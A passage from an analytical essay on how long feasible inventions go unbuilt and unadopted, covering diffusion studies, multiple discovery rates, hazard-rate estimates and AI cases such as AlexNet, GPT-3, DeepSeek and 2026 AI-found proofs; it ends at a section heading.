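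In one of his cases, a rival's success ended the delay. In 1929 an independent inventor, W. W. Odell, applied for a patent on running chemical reactions in a bed of powdered catalyst that behaves like a fluid. Oil companies did little with the idea until a competitor, Eugène Houdry, opened the first catalytic cracking plant in 1936. Standard Oil of New Jersey and its partners then tried to get around Houdry's patents. They did most of the development between 1938 and 1942, when they opened a plant using Odell's principle, 13 years after his application.

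### From first sale to wide use

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied how American farmers switched to seed bred by crossing different strains of corn. He fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of corn land planted with the new seed in each area:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

K is the share at which adoption levels off, a sets the starting date and b sets the speed. With t in years and b equal to 1, adoption goes from 12% to 88% of its final level in four years. Halving b doubles that to eight years.

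*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explains that hybrid seed yielded about 15% to 20% more corn everywhere, so it was worth most on good land. A 15% gain adds 7.5 bushels an acre where the old yield was 50, but only 3 where it was 20. Farmers with more to gain switched faster. Even in Iowa, most farmers first tried the seed on a small part of their land.

Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while some parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that level until after 1948. Much of the delay in Alabama came from a lack of suitable seed rather than from farmers being slow to adopt it. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to the places where they could sell the most, so good southern hybrids only began to appear in the mid-1940s.

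*Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) tested a similar model on twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railroads. *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* (Metcalfe) reports that, on average, 5 to 10 years passed before half the firms in an industry had begun using an important innovation. Differences in profitability and in the cost of the equipment accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in how fast innovations spread. Firms could also take years to go from first using a machine to relying on it. In a later study of 30 railroads, Mansfield found that over 70% took more than eight years to switch completely to diesel locomotives.

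#### Why factories were slow to electrify

Factory electrification took even longer. Thomas Edison developed his light bulb in 1879, but by 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* takes these figures from a 1990 article in which the economist Paul David tried to explain why computers had raised measured productivity so little.

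In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. When owners first tried electricity, they often replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts. That gained them almost nothing, according to the summary of David's work in *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats*. The large gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Owners could then remove the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order that materials moved through the factory.

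Few factory owners would knock down a sound building to save on shafts and belts. David found that electric motors supplied only slightly more than half of factory power by the early 1920s, four decades after the first power stations opened. The motor was on sale for nearly all of that time, so the delay is weak evidence of how long feasible inventions go unmade, and better evidence of how long an office might take to reorganise its work around AI.

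#### The 45-year average

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that countries adopted technologies on average 45 years after their invention, the longest delay that people commonly quote. Comin and Hobijn used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and estimated when each country began using each technology from the shape of its later growth in use.

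That number combines very different cases. In a 2008 draft of the paper, Comin and Hobijn reported an average of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39. The number covers both rich and poor countries, and it measures when a country started using a technology rather than when most people there had it. It is the wrong delay to use for forecasting how long an AI model will go unbuilt.

Newer technologies have spread faster. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, with individual lags ranging from 117 years for mechanical spindles to 2 years for 4G mobile networks. The table lists their more recent additions and the event they counted as the invention of each.

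| Technology | Event counted as the invention | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | first silicon solar cell, 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 years |
| Wind power | first reliable multi-megawatt turbine, 1978 | 23 years |
| 2G | first network launched, 1991 | 8 years |
| 3G | first public service, 2001 | 7 years |
| 4G | first commercial service, 2009 | 2 years |

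Part of the acceleration comes from the choice of starting dates. The lag for solar power is measured from a laboratory device, but the lag for mobile networks is measured from when customers could already use them. Recent technologies also can't have long lags yet, because the data end in 2023. The lag for 4G can't exceed 14 years in any country, and countries still without it would not be counted.

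The estimates are also imprecise. Fink and colleagues rejected an estimated lag as implausible only if it put adoption more than ten years before the invention, which is a wide margin when the average lag is two years. The speed-up is probably real, since it also appears across two centuries of older technologies, but the newest figures exaggerate it.

### Bicycles, shuttles and suitcases

The delay before invention is the one that matters for unbuilt AI models, and the evidence for it consists mostly of individual cases. The bicycle is a favourite. Crawford (2019), who writes about the history of progress, asks why nobody invented such a simple machine centuries earlier. The answer depends on which bicycle he means, because it arrived in stages:

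- In 1817 Karl Drais, a forest official in Baden, built a two-wheeled "running machine" that the rider pushed along with his feet. It was made of wood, with iron tyres.
- By the 1860s, French makers had attached pedals to the front wheel.
- Around 1870, makers enlarged the front wheel to get more speed. These machines had metal frames, wire spokes and solid rubber tyres.
- In 1885 John Starley produced the first commercially successful "safety bicycle", with a chain between the pedals and the wheel.
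- In 1888 John Dunlop introduced air-filled tyres.

The safety bicycle came fairly soon after it became possible. Wire-spoked wheels and metal frames were in use by about 1870, and Crawford thinks that cheap, precise chains also needed the metalworking of the later nineteenth century. If so, the wait was at most about 15 years. Robert Thomson had patented an air-filled tyre in the 1840s, before there were pedal bicycles to put it on.

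The long wait for Drais's machine is much harder to explain. A medieval wheelwright and blacksmith had everything needed to build one several centuries earlier. IEEE Spectrum points out that the machine was heavy and there were too few hard roads. Crawford replies that riders managed on dirt roads and pavements, and that roads improved only after bicycles were common. Bad roads might explain why few people bought the machine, but not why it was invented so late, since an inventor could have tried it on a single smooth path.

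Cycling UK credits the crop failure of 1816, which made horses expensive to feed. That may be why Drais returned to human-powered transport when he did, having built carriages of this kind from 1813 onwards. But the crop failure cannot explain the wait in earlier centuries. The Venetian engineer Giovanni Fontana described a human-powered carriage in the early 1400s, a French book of 1696 set its readers the problem of designing one, and several inventors built four-wheeled versions in the eighteenth century. People wanted human-powered transport and some had money to spend on it, but they kept trying to improve the carriage when they should have been imitating a horse.

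So the running machine had been *runnable* for centuries, in the sense used earlier for old computers. Whether it was also *findable* depends on how hard it was to think of putting one wheel behind the other. Crawford doubts that balance was the obstacle, because people had long balanced in canoes and on horses. He favours the broader explanations that societies had too little surplus wealth to support inventors and that too few people thought of inventing at all. Both are plausible, but we can't test them with a single invention.

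The flying shuttle needed even fewer ingredients. People had been weaving by hand for thousands of years when John Kay added some wood and string to the loom in 1733. Crawford quotes the historian Anton Howes, who notes that Kay needed no science and had no special incentive. Competitors copied the shuttle without paying, and angry weavers drove Kay out of the country. Kay went ahead without much reward, so a lack of reward doesn't explain the wait very well.

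If the earliest patents count, the wheeled suitcase is mainly a case of slow adoption, although some people cite it as a late invention. Wheels were thousands of years old when Bernard Sadow, an American luggage executive, applied for a patent in 1970 on a suitcase with four small wheels and a strap. But other inventors had patented wheeled luggage decades before him, and few people had bought it. Demand probably came last, as more people flew, airports grew and porters became scarce. Department stores turned Sadow down at first, and he later blamed a belief that men would be too proud to roll their bags. An airline pilot, Robert Plath, came up with the upright version with a long handle in 1987.

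We can't tell from these stories how long a typical invention waits, because writers choose inventions whose delay is surprising and rarely write about those that arrived on time.

### The transistor that could not yet work

An old idea is not enough to show an overhang. In 1926 the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a US patent application for a device that would use an electric field to control the current through a thin film of copper sulphide. This is the principle of the field-effect transistor, the main type in today's computer chips. Bell Labs did not demonstrate a working transistor of any kind until December 1947.

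Bell Labs tried something close to Lilienfeld's principle in 1945 and failed. John Bardeen, a physicist there, worked out that electrons trapped at the surface of the material were shielding its interior from the electric field. The transistor he and Walter Brattain built in 1947 used a different design and much purer germanium, which wartime radar work had made available. Engineers built a practical field-effect transistor only around 1960, once they could grow a clean oxide layer on silicon.

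Lilienfeld's invention waited three decades after his patent application, mostly because suitable materials and an understanding of surfaces were lacking. The materials for Drais's machine had been available for centuries before anyone designed it. Enos counted a 79-year wait for the fluorescent lamp, starting from a French physicist's work in 1859. That wait was probably closer to Lilienfeld's case than to Drais's.

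### Papers that woke up late

Scientific papers provide a larger and less selective sample of neglected ideas. A *sleeping beauty* is a paper that researchers ignore for years and then suddenly cite heavily. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) searched for them among 22 million papers spanning more than a century.

Their measure compares a paper's citations with a straight line. The line runs from the number of citations in the year of publication to the number in the paper's best year. For every year in between, they take the distance by which the paper falls below the line, divide it by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none), and add up the results:

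B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores zero. A paper with no citations for 20 years and then 100 in a single year scores 950.

Earlier researchers had set fixed limits for how long a paper must go largely uncited and how many citations it must then attract, and had concluded that sleeping beauties were rare. Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield, for example, found delayed recognition in only about one paper in 10,000. Ke and colleagues found that papers' scores form a continuous range, from common mild delays to rare extreme ones, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Any estimate of how common sleeping beauties are therefore depends on the cutoff. Many of the extreme cases became important in a different field from the one they first appeared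 in.

That last finding supports the view that useful ideas can go unnoticed because the people who need them read other journals. But a late burst of citations doesn't prove that a paper was neglected. One of the highest-scoring papers, from 1958, describes a method for making graphite oxide. Researchers began citing it heavily after physicists isolated graphene in 2004, because the method then became far more useful, not because chemists had overlooked a way to make graphene for half a century. The number of papers published each year has also grown enormously, so an old paper can gain citations late even if its share of attention hardly changes.

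Mixture of experts, the idea behind DeepSeek's largest saving, is a similar case in AI. It was first published in 1991, but nobody then had models large enough to gain much from it, so counting from that date would greatly overstate how long the overhang lasted.

### Which delays carry over to AI

There is good evidence that the delay before wide use should be much shorter for AI. A farmer in Alabama had to wait for local seed, and a factory owner for a new building, but ChatGPT had its first million users within days. Reorganising work around it seems to take longer. OpenAI's figures show that the typical subscriber uses little of a model's reasoning, which suggests that many customers have adopted AI without changing how they work, much as early factories replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts.

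Rivals also copy quickly, as they did before software. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Imitators needed about 70% of the time and 65% of the money spent on the original. Competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years of launch. DeepSeek and Moonshot took only four months to follow o1, which is fast by that standard, and they had no factory to build first.

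Secrecy can slow copying. For about one in seven of Mansfield's products, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the original firm had practical knowledge that was not in its patents. AI companies now withhold much of such knowledge. This probably slows their competitors, but outsiders can't measure by how much without knowing what the companies are withholding.

Large budgets probably lengthen delays too. Mansfield found that firms were slower to adopt innovations that required a bigger investment. Those firms were buying proven equipment, whereas a company that pays for the first training run of its size doesn't know whether it will work. The extra risk should make the effect stronger, but the only evidence for that in AI is a handful of cases such as GPT-3.

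The evidence is weakest on the delay before invention. Crawford believes that gaps of several decades have almost disappeared, because well-funded teams now rush towards anything that looks possible. The AI cases examined so far are consistent with that, with delays of a few months to about four years. But they include only systems that somebody eventually built, so they leave out any feasible advance that is still unbuilt, just as a similar list made in 1800 would have left out the bicycle.

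## How often several teams make the same discovery

Nobody can list the inventions that are still unmade, but rival inventors provide indirect evidence of how long feasible inventions go unmade. If three teams make the same thing within two years of its last ingredient becoming available, it would have arrived at almost the same time even if one of them had given up. AlexNet was probably such a case, because Cireşan's group in Switzerland was already training similar networks. A discovery with no known rivals could have gone unmade for much longer.

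A *multiple discovery* is one that two or more people or teams make independently. If most discoveries are multiple, feasible ideas probably don't go undiscovered for long, at least once people are looking for them.

### Lists of famous coincidences

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray took rival telephone designs to the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Such coincidences are easy to collect. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150, covering the years 1420 to 1901. They had searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for every parallel discovery they could find, according to Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*. Robert Merton, another sociologist, had 264 cases by 1961. The largest collection is Simonton's, with 1,434, and it took a decade of manual searching, as Li, Lin and Wu (2025) recount in *Is Science Inevitable?*

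The idea that different people often make the same discovery independently is itself a multiple discovery. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) complained that scholars had been noticing the pattern afresh for at least a century and a half without taking the subject any further.

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), Stanford law professor Lemley goes furthest, concluding that two or more independent teams invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. But Ogburn and Thomas were looking for parallel discoveries, so their list doesn't show how many discoveries had no parallel. Lemley also cites evidence that between 90% and 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. That sample is skewed in a similar way, because patent owners can sue only if somebody else is using their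 invention, so inventions that nobody else thought of never reach court.

Merton also recognised that historians usually know who made a discovery, but not how many people worked on the same problem and failed. Without that number, we can't say how many people have to work on a problem before somebody is likely to solve it.

### Rates from more complete records

To calculate how often several teams make the same discovery, researchers need a set of discoveries chosen without regard to whether other teams also made them. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to assemble such a set.

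The earliest is a survey in Hagstrom's *Competition in Science* (1974). In spring 1966, 1,947 American academics answered questions about being "anticipated", now called getting scooped. About 63% said it had happened to them at least once, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes these projects were half finished on average, and so doubles the 1.2% to a risk of about 2.5% per project. Only about 23 people made up the 1.2%, so chance alone could have moved the 2.5% estimate anywhere between 1.4% and 3.4%. The estimate still fits the career total, since a scientist who ran a 2.5% risk on each of 39 projects would have a 63% chance of being scooped at least once.

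Structural biology offers better data. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit almost every result in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. Deposits are dated and usually stay confidential until the paper comes out, so the archive can be used to find teams that were doing the same work without seeing each other's results. Hill and Stein (2025) used it in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* to study what happens to scooped teams. They examined more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). Clancy reports that 2.9% of the proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Scooped teams received about 21% fewer citations, but most still published, so this count probably misses few of them.

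Patents give a much lower figure. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to whoever invented something first, even if someone else had applied earlier. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office opened an "interference" to decide who had invented it first. It issued 1,329 interference decisions between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compares these with 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period, which gives a rate of 0.02%.

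The highest figure comes from *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025). Potter took the roughly 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 on a Wikipedia timeline of inventions that had a profound effect on history, and looked for parallel efforts on each. For 105, or 55%, somebody else had at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked or seriously tried to build one. For 72, or 38%, somebody else had succeeded or come close.

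### Why the answers differ so much

The highest of these rates is over two thousand times the lowest, partly because the inventions differ in importance. Potter's inventions are among the most important ever made, while the patent figure includes minor improvements to products such as hinges and bottle caps.

Important problems attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. The most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. A discovery is more likely when more teams are looking for it, even if none of them is especially good. If five teams work independently on a problem and each has a 2% chance of solving it in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is nearly 10%.

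Li and colleagues found the same unevenness in four collections of multiple discoveries, including Merton's and Simonton's. Merton had assumed that the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution, which describes independent chance events that happen at a fixed average rate. With an average of one discoverer, only about one discovery in 14,000 would have exactly seven. Yet Potter mentions that seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other. Li and colleagues found that discoveries with many discoverers are more common than a Poisson distribution predicts. So discoveries don't all share a single rate, and an average of 2% or 3% can hide many discoveries that nobody else would have made.

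The measured rate depends as much on what counts as "the same discovery" as on the discovery's importance. Interferences count only people who filed for the same invention at about the same time. Clancy also looked at later applications that the patent office rejected because the idea was already patented. In a sample of 1.4 million patents, about 14% had blocked at least part of a later application within about ten years. Many of those applicants probably just narrowed their claims and tried again, so Clancy estimates that at most 8% of the inventions were reinvented in a decade. That upper limit works out to 0.8% a year, about 40 times the interference rate at the same patent office. Even this could be too low, because an inventor who finds an existing patent usually stops work and leaves no record.

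Potter's 55% figure is based on a very generous definition, which includes the transistor because of Lilienfeld's unbuildable 1926 design. Such a design is good evidence that others would have thought of the idea, but poor evidence of when they could have made it work. The 38% figure is more relevant here because it counts only successes and near-successes.

Fame may inflate both of Potter's figures, because historians have searched much harder for forgotten rivals of Thomas Edison than for rivals of lesser-known inventors. Potter acknowledges that less prominent inventions would be hard to study the same way, since hardly anybody has written about them. However, Potter found no clear trend in the rate between 1800 and 1970 and little difference between electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions. That gives some reason to think that important inventions in other fields, including software,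 have rivals about as often.

### From rates to waiting times

The *hazard rate*, h, is the chance per year that someone makes a discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. If it stays constant, the chance that a discovery remains unmade after T years is:

(1 − h)^T

Clancy uses this formula to estimate the chance that nobody else makes a discovery if a scientist abandons the project. Suppose the project takes a year and has a 2% to 3% risk of being scooped. If the same risk continues every year after the scientist gives up, the chance that nobody makes the discovery in the next 20 years is 54% to 67%. If the 2% to 3% is spread over a two-year project instead, the chance rises to 74% to 82%. By this estimate, if the scientists behind ordinary research results had given up, nobody else would have found most of those results within 20 years.

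Clancy supposes that the hazard rate for an important idea might be 10% a year. The chance that the idea is still undiscovered after 20 years would then be 12%.

Clancy chose the 10% as an illustration, but Potter's count allows a rough check. Assume that all 72 of the parallel successes came within five years of the first success. The other 118 inventions, or 62%, then went five years without a second success:

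(1 − h)⁵ = 0.62

This gives a hazard rate of about 9%, close to Clancy's figure. But Potter set no time limit for counting two efforts as parallel, and the result depends heavily on the limit we choose.

| Assumed gap within which all second successes came | Hazard rate | Median wait | Chance of no discovery in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 21% | 3 years | 1% |
| 5 years | 9% | 7 years | 15% |
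| 10 years | 5% | 15 years | 39% |
| 20 years | 2% | 29 years | 62% |

Several of Potter's examples support the shorter gaps. Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, and two designs for the electron microscope appeared in 1931 and 1932. But people remember these cases because the dates are so close. By contrast, inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, when Cyrus McCormick first operated his in the United States. Five years is a reasonable middle value for the gap, though anything from two to ten would be defensible.

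### Before anybody was looking

A bigger limitation is that the second success measures the hazard rate only after the first, when people are already working on the problem. The rate may have been far lower in earlier years.

An invention could be feasible for 30 years without anyone thinking of it. A magazine article might then draw attention to the problem, and three teams might start work, each with a 30% chance of success per year. After one team succeeds, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the others will do so within five years. A historian would record a multiple discovery, and the method in the table would give an estimated wait of about a year, although the actual wait was over 30 years, nearly all of it before anyone was looking.

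The calculated hazard rate can also be too low, because many rivals stop when they hear of the first success and some second discoveries never happen. This error is probably smaller for major inventions, since a rival who has nearly finished has good reason to carry on, but nothing similar limits the error from ignoring the quiet years.

Clancy worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people look for them beforehand. Potter partly disagrees, because the 190 inventions include some of this type, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of parallel efforts is still high. But Potter calls this weak evidence, because nobody has sorted the list into inventions that people expected to matter and those that surprised them.

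#### Scientists cut off from each other

Wars and political divisions partly solve the problem. If one group makes a discovery and another never hears about it, we can see whether the second group makes it too.

During World War I, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. In a study Clancy describes, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their subjects grew less alike in each year of the war. If the next discovery were always obvious to anyone with the right training, the subjects should have stayed more alike. But the war could also have caused some of the difference directly, because governments on each side needed their scientists to work on particular problems.

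The Cold War lasted much longer. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis told The New York Times in 1990 that one problem had stumped him for 20 years, although he had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When he asked a Soviet mathematician, he learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. The United States had plenty of able mathematicians but no equivalent of the school Andrei Kolmogorov built in Moscow, and American mathematicians did little work in those subfields for decades.

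This is good evidence that some feasible results can wait 20 years in a large, well-funded community, but it doesn't show how many do. Clancy adds that the number and influence of mathematics papers hardly changed after the Soviet Union collapsed and the two communities could share their work. Either the most important ideas had already spread between them, or both had found them independently.

### Whether the rivals were independent

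All of these rates depend on researchers being able to tell an independent discovery from a copy, which Potter often found difficult. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after examining a sample of Goodyear's, so Potter did not count them as independent. Werner von Siemens may have taken the idea of an electric tram from the Russian inventor Fyodor Pirotsky, but historians know only that Siemens had access to a publication about Pirotsky's work.

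*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) searches citation records by computer for pairs of papers that had the same influence on later research. Its definition of a simultaneous breakthrough covers both independent discoveries and single discoveries that the same authors split between several papers, so treating every such pair as evidence of rivalry would overstate the number of rivals.

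Li and colleagues use an even looser test. They count breakthroughs as a multiple discovery if the new papers displace the same earlier paper, meaning that later researchers cite the new work and stop citing the old. One of their examples is the structure of DNA in 1953, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson and Crick had relied on Franklin's X-ray measurements and might have taken much longer without them, so the two papers are poor evidence that either team could have made the discovery without the other.

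AI has made independence even harder to establish. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

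Records of who saw which file might settle part of this dispute, but not all of it. A company with thousands of AI agents could save a great deal of effort just by learning that a good mathematician thinks a certain method will work, even if it never sees a rival's proof. Two proofs can therefore have a common cause even if neither was copied from the other.

It is also unclear whether the two teams made the same discovery. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a different theorem, which shows that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force, as Terence Tao described in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity..." (November 2026). If the work was independent, Navier–Stokes would count as a multiple discovery under Potter's broadest definition but not under a strict one.

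### One trigger, several discoverers

Near-simultaneous proofs puzzled mathematicians long before AI wrote proofs. *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?* (Lipton, 2011) lists several problems that stayed open for decades until two people solved them at almost the same time. Lipton's colleague Ken Regan suggested a simple model. Suppose a theorem takes about 25 years to prove, roughly the average for Lipton's examples, and the chance of proving it is the same each year, about 4%. A second proof should then arrive within a year of the first only about 4% of the time. Lipton thought such coincidences were more common than that among the big results in his own field.

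Several readers objected to the constant rate. They argued that a new tool makes problems easier for everyone in the field at once. The mathematician Tim Gowers gave the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional spaces. Only one person proved it, but earlier work by Richard Hamilton had made it far more approachable, so the chance of a second proof had risen too.

Another reader described a more extreme case from the mathematics of knots. Within a few days in the autumn of 1984, four groups sent the same journal announcements of the same new formula for telling knots apart. The editors were satisfied that the groups had worked independently, and published a joint paper under all six authors' names. The formula is called the HOMFLY polynomial, after their initials. A recent discovery by Vaughan Jones had inspired all four groups, but the reader thought that mathematicians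 could easily have found the formula in the 1960s by a more elementary route. If so, they could have found it about 20 years earlier, and the four groups found it at almost the same time because Jones's discovery led them all to it.

Near-simultaneous discovery therefore doesn't rule out a long overhang. Whether there was one depends on what brought the rivals to the problem at the same time. Lemley names two common triggers, which have opposite implications. If batteries suddenly become cheap and several companies launch portable devices, the devices were not affordable earlier, so there was little overhang. If customers suddenly want something that companies could have built for years, rivals may also appear together, but after a long delay. Like new demand, a hint about where to look can prompt several teams to build something that was already feasible. The joint arrival of R1 and Kimi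 k1.5 soon after o1 is therefore little evidence of how long reasoning models had been feasible.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The hypothesis was that the work any method needs in the worst cases must grow at least exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI released its result on 26 October, and The New York Times reported it in "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science" (2026). In "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026), Anthropic wrote that one of its internal models had found the core of the company's method on 16 October, without human input.

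Researchers had worked with the hypothesis for about 25 years. If the chance of a refutation were a constant 4% a year, the chance of a second one within a month of the first would be about one in 300. A shared cause is much more likely, and the obvious candidate is that both companies' models had just become good enough to refute it. The timing could also make sense if either company had heard that a refutation existed.

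If better models triggered the refutation, they were a new input, like the cheap batteries, and the overhang was short. But people may have been able to find the method without them. Lance Fortnow noted in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. This is only weak evidence, because simplifying a proof is far easier than finding one. If one of the simpler proofs needs nothing that computer scientists lacked in 2005, the refutation could have been found about two decades earlier, even though two companies reached it in the same month.

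## Money, people, incentives and attention compared

An unbuilt system may have lacked money, people, incentives or attention, or a necessary idea may have been missing. Each explanation has its own test:

- Money: did the system cost more than any capable group could raise?
- People: were the necessary skills rare?
- Incentives: would the people able to build or release it have lost by doing so, or gained too little?
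- Attention: had nobody with the means seriously considered it?
- Missing idea: was a necessary step still unknown?

In the table, "yes" means the factor held the system back, and "partly" means it contributed to the delay or held back only some possible builders. The gap runs from when the hardware and data were available, or from when a finished model worked. AlexNet's gap therefore includes about a year of tuning that any team would have needed. The answers are judgements, and the last column rates how well the evidence supports them.

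| Case | Gap | Money | People | Incentives | Attention | Missing idea | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion-level chess on a PC | about 9 years | no | no | no | no | yes | high |
| GPT-2 | 5–6 years | no | no | no | no | yes | medium |
| AlexNet | about 2 years | no | partly | partly | yes | partly | medium |
| GPT-3 | about 2 years | partly | partly | partly | yes | no | medium |
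| Chinchilla's training rule | 2 years | no | no | partly | yes | no | medium |
| Reasoning models | up to 18 months | no | partly | no | partly | partly | low |
| DeepSeek-V3 | a few months to under 2 years | no | partly | partly | partly | partly | low |
| ChatGPT and rival chatbots | 8–22 months | no | no | yes | no | no | high |
| Unreleased models of 2026 | at least 3 months | no | no | yes | no | no | medium |

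Mythos Preview and OpenAI's fast improvement in pretraining loss are missing because outsiders know too little about how Anthropic and OpenAI achieved them.

### What the cases have in common

Attention mattered most for systems that nobody had built, while incentives mattered most for models that already worked. A company can hardly overlook a chatbot that its own staff use, but it may have good reasons not to sell it.

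The two longest gaps both involved missing ideas, partly because of where the count starts. GPT-2's gap shrinks to less than two years if we count from the publication of the transformer. When no idea was missing, the gap was never much longer than two years.

Money looks unimportant as a cause of delay, partly because a system by definition isn't feasible until somebody can afford it. The money test can therefore only detect cases like GPT-3, where the people who wanted to build the system were not the people who could easily pay for it.

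The computation needed to train AlexNet was already feasible a year earlier. Epoch AI lists a convolutional network that a Swiss group published in July 2011, which took about four hours to train and used 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. AlexNet needed about 18 times as much, so at the same speed the Swiss group could have done that much computation in about three days.

A shortage of skilled people is never rated higher than "partly", though this may be because it is hard to see from outside, since a team that fails for lack of skill usually publishes nothing. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, thought that skill mattered more than money. In a 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that Chinese companies had enough capital but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people. He also said that bans on advanced chips were a problem for DeepSeek but money never had been,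 though he had a hedge fund behind him, which most founders don't.

The sharpest disagreement is about why Google didn't build GPT-3. Gwern blames disbelief in scaling, while David Luan blames the internal market for computing. In an interview quoted on Summify, Luan says that anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do their own work. If each of 19 colleagues had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, and nobody could replace one who refused, the chance that all of them agreed would be about 1.4%. So moderate doubt among many people could have stopped a project that most of them supported.

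Google's leaders seem to have shared the doubt. SemiAnalysis reports that Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, wrote an early memo predicting that language models would dominate the world's computing. Google's decision makers mostly ignored it, and some laughed at it. Disbelief still seems the better explanation, because management could have overruled the market for computing if it had believed Shazeer.

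### Why inventors hold back

Economists have long expected companies to invest too little in invention. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives three reasons. Invention is risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Competitors can copy much of the result. Knowledge costs almost nothing to share, so any price the inventor charges will discourage some uses of it.

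Arrow suggests that a large company can reduce the first problem by running many projects that are each small compared with its revenue. Google could easily have made GPT-3 one of those projects, since its $5 million cost was 0.025% of a $20 billion research budget. Fear of losing that money therefore can't explain much of why Google didn't build it.

Copying is a more serious concern. *Are we in an AI overhang?* points out that trained models lack the legal protection that a new drug has, so if many companies build similar models, competition could drive their profits towards zero. Its author doubted this would matter while there was still so much human work for AI to replace. But competition can push prices down quickly. After DeepSeek cut its prices in May 2024, Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, cut the price of an entry-level model within five days. ByteDance then matched DeepSeek's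 price with its best model, and other large companies followed.

DeepSeek published its methods anyway. Liang told an interviewer that the company lost nothing by publishing, because its advantage lay in its team's ability to innovate. Arrow also expected the shortage of investment to be worst in basic research, whose results are mainly useful for further research, and thought such research would need funders who did not judge it by profit and loss. In line with this, AlexNet came from a university, OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek without asking it for a product. Chinchilla is an exception, since it came from a laboratory owned by Google.

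#### The monopolist's smaller gain

Arrow also compared a monopolist's incentive to invent with a newcomer's. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year and an invention would raise that to $120 million. If the invention is a big enough improvement, a newcomer who made it could earn the full $120 million a year. The monopolist would gain only the $20 million difference, because the new profit replaces the old one.

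This resembles Google's position with LaMDA, which threatened its income from search advertising. Arrow's model covers cheaper ways of making an existing product, and it assumes that no rival can enter the monopolist's market. That assumption stopped holding for Google when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Once a rival threatens the old profit, refusing to release a competing product no longer protects it. Google released Bard less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

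### Why a known opportunity can stay open

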